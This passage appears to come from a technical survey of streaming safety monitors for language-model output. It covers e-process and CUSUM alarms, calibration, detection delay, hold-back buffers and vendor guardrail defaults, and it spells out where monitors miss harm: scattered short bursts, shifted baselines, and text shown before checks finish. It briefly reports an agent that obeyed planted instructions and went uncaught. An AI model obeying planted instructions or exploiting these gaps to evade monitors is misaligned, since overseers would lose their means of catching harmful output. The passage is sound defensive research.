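Other methods keep a running total of evidence and limit the chance that it *ever* crosses a threshold, however long the response is. Ordinary significance tests don't limit this chance. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li studied a common method for detecting changes in a model that grades other models' output. The method repeats a test at the 5% level on a rolling window each time a new score arrives, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

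The alternative is an e-process, which works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets at each token that the response is harmful. The bets are designed to be fair or unfavourable if the response is harmless, so the expected wealth then never exceeds 1, whenever the gambler stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on a harmless response is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1% per response, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1,000.

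In the artificial example, the natural bet multiplies the wealth by e^(s − 0.5) at each token, where s is the token's score. This factor is the score's probability density under harmful text divided by its density under harmless text, and it averages exactly 1 over harmless tokens. In harmful text, the logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.5 per token on average, so it takes about 14 tokens to reach the required 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, if the harm begins at the first token.

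Harm often begins later in a response, and the monitor is then slow to detect it. In harmless text the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.5 per token, so after 1,500 harmless tokens it is around −750, and the monitor would need about 1,500 harmful tokens to return to its starting value. Resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 avoids this delay, but each reset adds wealth that the bets did not win, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. With the same threshold of 1,000, resets would increase the share of harmless 2,000-token responses that raise an alarm from at most 0.1% to about 27%.

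*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) allows resets by giving each new segment a smaller share of the error budget. The method is designed to stop a model once it has enough information for its answer, but dividing the budget this way would work for an alarm too. The j-th segment gets 6/(π²j²) of the budget, and the shares add up to 1. For a total error rate of 10%, the threshold starts at about 16.4 and reaches 411 by the fifth segment.

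This growth adds little delay because evidence multiplies from token to token. In the artificial example, a total false-alarm probability of 0.1% would require a threshold of about 1.6 billion after 1,000 resets, and harmful text would still reach it in about 42 tokens. This is only slightly slower than detection with the 64-token window.

The larger problem is knowing what a fair bet is. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses e-processes to detect text that carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern linking a model's word choices to secret random numbers. Human writing has no connection to those numbers, so the test statistic has a known distribution for human text. No similar definition of harmless text fixes the distribution of its risk scores, so the builder has to estimate it.

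Correlated scores make this harder because the bet must be fair at every token given all the earlier scores, not just on average. If neighbouring scores in the artificial example have a correlation of 0.5, a harmless token that scores 2 is followed by one with an expected score of 1, the same as in harmful text. The bet then strongly favours the gambler, and a brief run of high scores can cause a false alarm.

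Estimation errors have a similar effect. With plain running estimates of the scores' mean and variance, Shihab and colleagues' method stopped too early 12.4% of the time on grade-school maths problems, against a target of 10%. Adding safety margins to the estimates reduced this to 8.3%.

### How calibration changed one detector

Ettifouri and colleagues built their detector of failing mathematical solutions on an e-process and added resets. The detector accumulates evidence whenever its repetition-and-entropy score, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeds a baseline meant to represent healthy text.

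They first set this baseline at 0.15. Healthy solutions had an average score of 0.23, so evidence built up almost everywhere, and the detector raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of all solutions. They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of token scores in healthy solutions. The table shows the results with the new baseline for the full-precision model and the version compressed to 4-bit numbers. About 38% of solutions were bad, so random alarms would have had a precision of about 0.38.

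| | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Recall | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Calibration made a useless alarm modestly informative, but the detector still flagged about 20% of healthy solutions, well above its nominal limit of 5%. Ettifouri and colleagues explain that a percentile over pooled tokens doesn't ensure fair bets at every point in a solution, and that the resets break the guarantee anyway. These figures are uncertain because they had only 100 problems and did not strictly separate the solutions used for calibration from those used for testing.

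It would have been more direct to record the highest total that each healthy solution reached and set the alarm threshold from those maxima. This targets the false-alarm rate per solution, and it works however the detector accumulates evidence.

### One threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple approach with e-valuator, an existing method that uses e-processes. Their own monitors applied one calibrated threshold to the raw score, in an average-case version and a high-confidence version. E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step of a response. Each classifier uses all the scores so far to estimate how likely the response is to be good, and e-valuator turns these estimates into a running total of evidence. One version of e-valuator raises an alarm at the threshold from Ville's inequality, and the other sets its threshold using the highest totals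 in successful calibration responses.

The tests covered mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, red-teaming conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model, and the FineHarm dataset. The simple monitors were competitive overall and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through an incorrect mathematical solution. They also caught the largest number of harmful responses on FineHarm. The calibrated version of e-valuator caught more on the red-teaming conversations, and the e-valuators caught more incorrect mathematical solutions, though much later.

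Each monitor's delay is averaged only over the responses it caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower. This may explain part of the difference in speed. Still, the simple threshold needs far fewer components, and the extra classifiers gave no consistent advantage.

False alarm rates stayed within their targets, except that the Ville version of e-valuator exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. A likely reason is that Ville's inequality assumes the bets are fair, but this version has to estimate the evidence from limited data.

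The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. On FineHarm, where the detector had been trained on the same kind of data, the monitors caught nearly all harmful responses. A general-purpose guard scored the red-teaming conversations, and recall there stayed below 80%. A similar gap appeared when token log-probabilities replaced a trained verifier. The target false-alarm rates discussed run from 5% to 50%, so the comparison is of little use for a chat service that can tolerate only 0.1%.

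### Unequal costs

Developers can choose a threshold by fixing a limit on false alarms, or by weighting each kind of error and minimising the weighted total. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts at 50, the rate of missed attacks at 5, and the false-alarm rate on "hard negatives" at 2. Hard negatives are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The researchers accepted occasional false alarms on these but wanted almost none on ordinary traffic. The data for setting the threshold contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the final test scores.

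These weights count the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed attack rate. Because harmless prompts are far more common than attacks, a single false alarm still counts for much less than a single missed attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, missing one counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Under the team's earlier weights of 50 and 1, it would count as much as about 200. The team abandoned those weights because the probes missed too many attacks.

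Weights allow a few more false alarms when this catches many more attacks. A hard limit doesn't allow this trade, but it is easier to explain and check. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits and found the sudden jumps in the resulting score confusing. A limit on alarms per day may still be the natural starting point for a service with a fixed number of human reviewers.

The right balance also depends on what the alarm triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about fraud using synthetic voices and video, gives the example that a call-back before a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. Likewise, a chat service can set a much lower threshold for a silent second check than for ending the conversation.

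### When harm is rare

When harmful responses are rare, precision stays low even under a strict limit on false alarms. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with 90% recall will catch 90 harmful responses in a million. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless responses, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

The table shows how the same monitor's precision changes with the share of responses that are harmful.

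| Harmful responses | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

Operators rarely know this share exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises reporting precision for a range of plausible values. It also warns against calculating precision from false-alarm rates on deliberately difficult harmless cases, because a monitor may raise fewer false alarms on typical traffic.

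The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, gives a quick way to calculate the odds of harm after an alarm. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900. Multiplying it by the odds before the alarm (1 to 9,999) gives about 0.09 to 1. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violent crime, uses this relation to show how high the ratio must be when events are rare. If 1% of cases are positive, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the alarms to be right.

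If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor's recall must be 9,999 times its false-positive rate for half of its alarms to be right. A monitor with 90% recall could then flag no more than 0.009% of harmless responses, and conformal risk control would need more than 11,000 harmless calibration responses to set any threshold. Published monitors are far below this ratio. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and caught about 91% of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of its alarms would be right.

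A strict limit on false alarms can also change which detector is best. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting a safety classifier reason before giving its verdict improved overall accuracy but cut its recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of Gao's secondary monitors for agents had an AUC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed planted instructions. A builder should therefore compare detectors by their recall at the false-alarm rate the service can tolerate.

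At 8% precision, a service that cuts off every flagged response stops about 11 harmless ones for each harmful one. That may be acceptable for a monitor that screens for nerve agent recipes, but would be hard to defend for one that screens for rude language.

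## Cumulative sums and the shortest possible detection delay

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence for as long as it continues to suggest harm, so there is no window length to choose. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control.

### How CUSUM works

CUSUM keeps one running total, W, which starts at zero. In the artificial example, the update at each token is

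Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.5).

This cumulative sum is the e-process with resets described earlier, on a logarithmic scale. The amount added, sₜ − 0.5, is the logarithm of the bet at that token, and statisticians call it the log-likelihood ratio. The total keeps falling back to zero in harmless text and climbs steadily in harmful text.

The table runs the rule on ten tokens, of which the last five are harmful.

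| Token | Score | Amount added | Sum without resets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at token 10, the fifth harmful one. (A realistic threshold would be much higher.) The high score at token 3 has no lasting effect because token 4 cancels it. The low score at token 9 only slows the sum's rise.

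The CUSUM equals the sum without resets minus the lowest value that sum has reached, including its starting value of zero. At token 10 this is 1.1 − (−2.1) = 3.2. Xie and colleagues explain that this amounts to trying every possible starting point for the change and keeping the one with the strongest evidence. In effect, the rule sets a new window length at every token. It also estimates that the harm began just after the last token where the CUSUM was zero. Here it correctly gives token 6, and a reviewer could start reading there.

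CUSUM repeatedly runs an older test by Abraham Wald, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches either an upper threshold ("harmful") or a lower one ("harmless"). It sets the lower threshold at zero and starts again each time the verdict is "harmless". *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts the 1948 proof that no test with the same error rates needs fewer independent observations on average than Wald's.

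### Lorden's bound

No monitor can be both very fast and almost free of false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how the two trade off. To a first approximation,

delay ≥ ln(average run length) / D.

In the formula, D is the information per token, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio of a harmful token. It is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. To limit false alarms to one in a million tokens, a monitor must accumulate ln(1,000,000) nats of evidence, and each harmful token adds D nats on average.

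The worst-case delay in the formula is an average over the harmful text, but it assumes the least favourable starting point and preceding harmless text. Later researchers proved the same first-order limit for a less pessimistic definition that also averages over the preceding text.

In the artificial example, D is 0.5 nats. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per 2,000-token response corresponds to about one false alarm in 2 million tokens. The natural logarithm of 2 million is 14.5, so the bound is 14.5 / 0.5 = 29 tokens. The 64-token window, set for the same false-alarm rate, takes about 37 tokens.

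The bound becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, so 29 tokens is not a strict minimum. A standard approximation puts the CUSUM threshold that meets the target at about 12.7 and the average delay at about 26 tokens when the sum starts from zero. This delay is 11 tokens shorter than the window's. Using 14.5 itself as the threshold is simpler and gives a delay of 29 tokens, with fewer false alarms than the target allows. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at every false-alarm rate, if the scores are independent and the builder knows both distributions.

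In this example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 tokens of delay. Improving the detector has a much larger effect, because D grows with the square of the shift in the scores. If harmful text raised the average score by 2 instead of 1, the bound would fall from 29 tokens to about 7.

Correlation between scores, by contrast, lengthens the shortest possible delay. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, each token provides only a sixth of a nat of information, and the bound rises to 87 tokens. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes similar asymptotic bounds for dependent observations, along with procedures that meet them. A builder who ignored the correlation and kept the threshold of 12.7 would get a false alarm every few hundred tokens instead of every 2 million.

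Average run length is also an awkward target for a chat service, where the concern is interrupted responses. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports an argument that, in surveillance, the chance of a false alarm within a stretch of fixed length is often the better measure. For independent scores, it is easy to convert between the two measures, as shown above. For real text, the builder can calibrate the threshold on the highest value the cumulative sum reaches in each response, as with any other rule.

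### How much to subtract

The 0.5 in the recursion is halfway between the average harmless score (0) and the average harmful score (1), so the builder still has to guess the average harmful score to use CUSUM. The table shows how a wrong guess affects the approximate average delay, in tokens. All three rules have about one false alarm in 2 million tokens.

| Average harmful score | CUSUM subtracting 0.5 | CUSUM subtracting 0.25 | Mean of 64 tokens |
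|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 26 | 32 | 37 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 19 |

The first CUSUM does badly when the harm is weaker than expected, because the amount it adds then averages zero and the total only wanders. Even the window is faster. The second CUSUM gives up a few tokens on strong shifts and is much faster on weak ones. A builder who is unsure should therefore tune CUSUM to the weakest shift worth catching. (The thresholds differ too. The second CUSUM needs one of about 23.7.)

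With enough data and capacity, a classifier trained with cross-entropy on individual tokens learns to output a logit equal to the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. The natural amount to add to the cumulative sum at each token is therefore the logit minus the midpoint between its average on harmless tokens and its average on harmful ones.

### A test on hallucinations

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between Lorden's bound and real detectors. The single-author study uses one corpus, RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contain at least one hallucination. The task is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the first hallucination begins.

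Each token has 33 features, including text statistics, the generating model's log-probabilities and signals from a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Itkin estimated that these features carry about 3.5 nats per token. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the bound is ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

The table compares this with the detectors, all set to the same average run length. The delays cover only the onsets that each detector caught.

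| Detector | Average delay in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a memory from token to token, so it can accumulate evidence even without CUSUM. The combination in the last row, which Itkin calls a learned CUSUM, detected the change nearly three times as fast as the linear classifier. A CUSUM with the wrong distributions did worst, with a delay of about 41 tokens, because Itkin fitted a separate bell curve to each feature and the resulting log-likelihood ratios were very inaccurate.

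Itkin then split the reduction in detection delay, from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens, into steps. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees, which score each token better, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the decision trees cut it by another 4.5, about a third as much. Switching to the recurrent network cut it by a final 1.9, which is within the noise. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens, give or take 0.7.

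This split has a weakness, because each delay is averaged over a different set of onsets. The decision trees without CUSUM caught 40% of onsets and the learned CUSUM caught 24%, so some of the learned CUSUM's speed may come from missing the hard cases. Itkin also reports a delay of 56 to 66 tokens when each miss is counted as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer.

These results look even weaker next to a monitor that ignores the text and fires at random, on average once every 100 tokens. Suppose a hallucination begins at token 50 of a 125-token answer. The random monitor would stay silent before the onset and fire after it 32% of the time, with an average delay of 33 tokens, which is about what the linear classifier achieved. Including misses in the average would raise the random monitor's delay to about 62 tokens, within the real detectors' range. The comparison is rough,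 since onsets and lengths vary, but it suggests that all such tests should include a random baseline. The learned CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is clearly better than chance, but its recall isn't.

The cause is the very loose limit on false alarms. Itkin set the average run length to 100 tokens to match a 1% false-alarm rate per token, but a typical answer in the corpus has about 120 tokens. If the false alarms were spread evenly, they would interrupt about 70% of the clean answers.

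Hallucinations in RAGTruth are also short, averaging about 11 tokens, and only about a third last longer than that. The false statement has often ended by the time the learned CUSUM raises an alarm, but Lorden's bound assumes that the change lasts until the alarm.

Even so, Itkin's explanation of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens is useful to builders. For any score, one can estimate the information it delivers per token as

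(average harmful score − average harmless score)² / (2 × variance of the harmless scores).

This formula assumes that the scores are roughly bell-shaped and independent. It gives the correct value, 1/2, in the artificial example. Itkin measured 0.78 nats per token for the learned score, compared with 3.5 nats in the features. Dividing ln(100) by 0.78 predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, so the weaker score accounts for a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of two seems to come from the correlation between neighbouring scores, which was 0.94. However, the usual correction for this correlation predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long.

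Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the formula unchanged, so recalibrating a detector's confidence this way can't shorten the delay. A more flexible recalibration raised the information by only 12%. Itkin also added features based on whether resampled answers contradicted each other. These features contained new information, but the retrained detector was no faster. The 1.3-token bound is therefore a poor target for them. The bound reflects every difference between the two distributions, including differences in spread that a running total of one score can't easily use.

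### CUSUM on entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues used CUSUM to find adversarial suffixes in user prompts, on the benchmark described earlier. Their detector needs no training:

1. It computes the entropy at each token of the service's fixed instructions and takes the median as the normal level. The typical distance from the median gives the scale.
2. It subtracts the normal level from the entropy at each token of the user's prompt and divides by the scale.
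3. It feeds the results to a CUSUM and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

CUSUM had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.85 on the six models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the windowed surprisal score described earlier. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67, since half of them were attacks. CUSUM's largest gain was on Llama-2-7B, from 0.74 to 0.82. On Vicuna-7B the two methods tied on F1, and ranking prompts by their single most surprising token worked better than ranking them by CUSUM.

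CUSUM was also good at locating the attack. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks with every alarm inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless. With the sliding windows, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts had alarms solely inside the suffix. But CUSUM's F1 score and the 20% figure imply that it flagged roughly a fifth of all harmless prompts. A CUSUM alarm would therefore be a poor reason to block a user, though it might help decide which prompts a guard model should check.

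Here accumulating scores mattered more than which score was used, the opposite of Itkin's result. On Llama-2-7B, replacing the highest single-token score with CUSUM raised F1 by 0.12 for entropy and 0.14 for surprisal. The results probably differ because an adversarial suffix runs to the end of the prompt, so the change persists, whereas most hallucinations end within a dozen tokens.

The result may partly reflect prompt length, however. The main version subtracts only the normal level, so in harmless text the total has no downward drift and can rise as the prompt gets longer. Subtracting a further 0.5 per token, as a textbook CUSUM might, lowered F1 on nearly every model, while adding 0.5 per token raised it on all six. The addition makes the total partly a measure of length, and prompts with a suffix may be longer than ordinary questions. Ranking the prompts by length alone, as Mallappa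 did for reasoning attempts, would show how much of the gain comes from length.

The advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one family of attacks out while setting the threshold and then tested on that family, the main version had average F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49, while the windows had 0.47 to 0.51. Only the version that adds 0.5 still scored slightly higher than the windows.

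### CUSUM as a trigger for trying again

An alarm can also send the model back to an earlier point in its text. Ettifouri and colleagues added this step to their detector of failing mathematical solutions. The 4-bit model's accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on 100 grade-school problems, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model generated 28% more tokens.

In their follow-up, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues tested a redesigned monitor on harder problems. Every 32 tokens, the monitor scores the last 64 for uncertainty, repetition and sudden changes in entropy. It then compares the score with those of reference windows at about the same position in successful solutions, because normal scores can drift as a solution gets longer.

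The monitor converts the rank into a change in the total. A window whose score falls in the middle of the reference scores lowers the total by about 0.6, and one whose score only 1% of the reference windows match or exceed raises it by about 1.7. The alarm threshold on the MATH-500 problems was 11.4, so a total starting at zero sets off an alarm after about seven of these high-scoring windows in a row, or 256 tokens.

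After an alarm, the software deletes everything generated since shortly before the total last rose above zero. The model then continues with a lower temperature, a repetition penalty and a ban on the suspicious phrases. Ettifouri and colleagues call the method "CUSUM-shaped" because they do not claim that CUSUM theory applies to overlapping, dependent windows.

The experiment used 500 problems, each run three times. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.5 to 2.8 points, and the model generated 5% more tokens. The interventions fixed 53 answers and broke 28. Intervening at random positions had no effect, though those interventions were less than half as frequent.

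The gain did not carry over to Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, where accuracy was 16.7% without the monitor and 16.6% with it. Ettifouri and colleagues had raised the threshold from 11.4 to 47.7 to keep the false-alarm rate on successful solutions at just under 5%. Starting from zero, the sum would now need about 29 windows in the top 1%, or 960 tokens, to set off an alarm. The monitor intervened in 4.6% of solutions, compared with 22.6% on MATH-500. The first threshold was set using only 62 successful solutions, three of which set off the alarm, so part of the difference could be chance.

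The experiments offer little evidence for CUSUM itself. In a single run on MATH-500, a version without resets had the same accuracy, 56.2%, while raising fewer alarms and using fewer tokens. Nobody had marked where the solutions went wrong, so the researchers couldn't measure recall or detection delay.

### When CUSUM is better than a window

CUSUM is a better choice than a fixed window when harmful text keeps the scores high for a long stretch of unpredictable length, as weapons instructions probably would. In that case it reacts sooner at the same false-alarm rate, and it stores only one number. It should work well with the steady scores of a detector like Qwen3Guard-Stream, but none of these studies ran it on such a detector's scores for harmful chat responses, so its advantage there is still theoretical.

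CUSUM can lose its advantage if the amount it adds at each token is wrong. Itkin's bell-curve CUSUM was slower than a plain linear classifier, and Ettifouri and colleagues' first detector fired on almost everything because it subtracted less than the average healthy score. A small constant error affects a window mean less because it only shifts the mean slightly, while CUSUM adds the error again at every token.

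Both rules work less well when the baseline changes with the topic. If the average harmless score in the artificial example rose from 0 to 0.3 in conversations about chemistry, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 3,000 tokens, and the 64-token window would raise one in fewer than 1,000. If the baseline rose above the amount that CUSUM subtracts, the total would climb throughout the response and would certainly set off the alarm if the response were long enough. Comparing each score with normal scores at the same position or on the same topic helps if there is enough harmless text to compare with.

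CUSUM is also poor at catching isolated bursts. Four ordinary harmful tokens raise the total by only 2 on average, far below a threshold of 12.7, and four harmless tokens then bring it back down. A response with brief harmful phrases scattered through it may therefore never set off the alarm, whereas a count of suspicious tokens over the whole response would keep growing. For a single slur or password, theory favors the simplest rule, a threshold on the latest score alone. Xie and colleagues note that this rule gives the best chance of catching a change at the very first token. An operator concerned about both kinds of harm can run it alongside CUSUM, as long as they count the false alarms of the two together.

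## Holding back text while it is checked

Detection delay matters to the user only if the service has already shown the text. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) deals with video that people watch while a model generates it. It measures exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer has already seen. In a chat, the equivalent is the number of harmful tokens that reach the user before the service can act.

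A hold-back buffer keeps the newest B tokens hidden from the user. If the monitor needs d harmful tokens to raise an alarm (the detection delay), the user sees d − B of them, or none if B is at least d. Harmful text that the monitor misses still reaches the user.

### Four ways to release text

Suppose a model writes a 500-token response at 50 tokens per second. The harmful text begins at token 201, and the monitor raises an alarm at token 240, the 40th harmful token. The table compares four ways to release the text, ignoring the time each check takes. The waits don't include the time the model needs to produce its first token.

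| Release rule | Extra wait for the first text | Harmful tokens shown | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at once, retract after an alarm | None | 40 | Text stops or disappears while they are reading it |
| Hold back 32 tokens | 0.64 seconds | 8 | A short pause, then a steady flow |
| Release in checked chunks of 20 tokens | 0.4 seconds | 20 | Text arrives in bursts |
| Wait for the full response | 10 seconds | None | A long pause, then everything at once |

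The fixed buffer gives every token the same 32 tokens of protection, while the protection in a chunk depends on the token's position. The first token of a chunk waits for 19 others, and the last one goes out as soon as the chunk passes its check. Chunks can end where sentences end, so a guard model never has to check half a sentence, but a long sentence makes the user wait longer.

A buffer mainly delays the start of the response. Once the model has finished and the final check has passed, the service can release all the remaining tokens together, so the end of the response arrives with little delay. A reader who is slower than the model may notice only the pause at the start.

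### How long the buffer should be

A 32-token buffer hides a harmful stretch completely only if the alarm comes within 32 tokens of the stretch's start. The average delay is a poor guide to how often this happens. In the artificial example, the CUSUM monitor takes about 26 harmful tokens on average to raise an alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per response, but its delay varies so much that a 32-token buffer would completely hide only about three-quarters of long harmful stretches. Hiding 95% of them would take a buffer of about 45 tokens, or 0.9 seconds. The 64-token window, with an average delay of 37 tokens, would need an even longer buffer.

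A builder should therefore measure how long the alarm takes to fire after the harm begins, using harmful responses labeled with that starting point, and set the buffer near the longest delay.

The buffer also has to hold the tokens the model writes while the check runs. Microsoft estimates that each point where its cloud service checks text adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens per second produces up to five more tokens in that time.

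Kavumba and colleagues use the ratio of the guard's time per decision to the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token goes out. If it is between 1 and 2, about one extra token can reach the user. A buffer can hide the extra tokens, but if the guard is always slower than the model, the user ends up seeing text at about the guard's speed.

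### Checking one chunk while the model writes the next

A service that releases text in chunks can pause the model during each check or let it keep writing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *SentGuard*, using a guard with 4 billion parameters. Punctuation marks divide the response into chunks, and at the end of each chunk the guard reads the user's request and the response so far. The user sees only chunks that have passed.

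The researchers estimated the added time by replaying responses as simulated streams in which no alarm occurred. The responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds on average.

| Method | Added time at 20 to 160 tokens per second | Added time at 320 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the full response | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Pause the model for each check | 576 ms | 576 ms |
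| Check in parallel with writing | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

Pausing generation for each of the 16 checks adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the checks run in parallel, the guard checks one chunk while the model generates the next. Even at 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to generate, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready and only the last check adds to the total time.

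Users wait much longer for the first text with a single check at the end than with parallel checking. At 50 tokens per second, the first chunk would appear after about 0.24 seconds with parallel checking, while a user waiting for the full response would see nothing for 3.2 seconds. The two methods look equally good in the table because it shows only when the response finishes.

At 320 tokens per second a queue forms, because the model writes a chunk in 31.25 milliseconds but the guard still needs 36 to check it. Each chunk waits 4.75 milliseconds longer than the one before, so the sixteenth waits 71. Adding the last check gives a total delay of 107 milliseconds, 4.75 more than Yu and colleagues report. Either delay is tolerable, but the queue grows for as long as the response does, and a 2,000-token response would finish almost a second late.

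With these chunks and this guard, the queue starts to form at about 278 tokens per second. Longer chunks would raise that limit, but the user would wait longer for each one. A guard that reads the whole response so far could catch up by skipping to the newest chunk and clearing everything before it with one check.

In a live service, checks would probably start to queue sooner than in the simulation. They take longer when many users are active, and the guard has less time for each sentence when several short ones come in a row.

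SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, but this figure does not measure how much harmful text a user would have seen. SentGuard also flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point, which is far too many for a service that withholds text after every alarm.

### What commercial products do

Commercial products differ mainly in whether they show text before or after checking it. The table gives the defaults in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Microsoft's *Content streaming* and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

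| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Streaming with output checks is off; once a developer turns it on, users see text before the check | Check each chunk before showing it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Check chunks before showing them | Show at once and check in the background |
| Azure OpenAI | Check chunks before showing them | Show at once and check in the background |
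| OpenAI Guardrails | Wait for the full response | Show at once and check in parallel |

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers add checks, called rails, to a model's input and output. By default, it checks chunks of 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection. It notes that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the wait but may miss violations that cross a boundary.

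The overlap improves detection, but users can still see part of a harmful passage before it is detected. If the passage runs from token 180 to token 220, the second check covers all of it, but the user has already seen the first 21 tokens. The check may also lack necessary context if the passage depends on something more than 50 tokens before the boundary.

The "stream_first" setting is True by default, which sends text to the user before checking it. If harm begins at the start of a 200-token chunk, the user can receive 200 harmful tokens before the check begins. Setting it to False hides each chunk until it passes, but at 50 tokens per second the user waits four seconds while the model writes the first 200 tokens. NVIDIA's example of a "safety-first" configuration uses 300-token chunks, which would take six seconds each.

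NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average wait for the first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, over 20 requests to GPT-4o. These measurements used the default order, in which the service displays text before checking it, so they show how much time a service saves by displaying unchecked text. Users would wait longer than 0.55 seconds if the service checked each chunk first.

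Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, holds back one or more chunks of text by default until the check is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if it finds a violation. This mode does not support masking, which replaces sensitive details such as phone numbers with a placeholder, presumably because the service cannot mask text it has already sent.

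Bedrock's agents have a separate setting for how often to check their output. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a draft for the company's European cloud, gives a default of every 50 characters, or about a dozen English tokens. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks of text.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI also buffers and checks each chunk before release by default, which some developers find annoying. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, describes text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. It suggests switching to Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter or using a function that smooths out the display. Smoothing keeps the check before release, so it seems better to try first.

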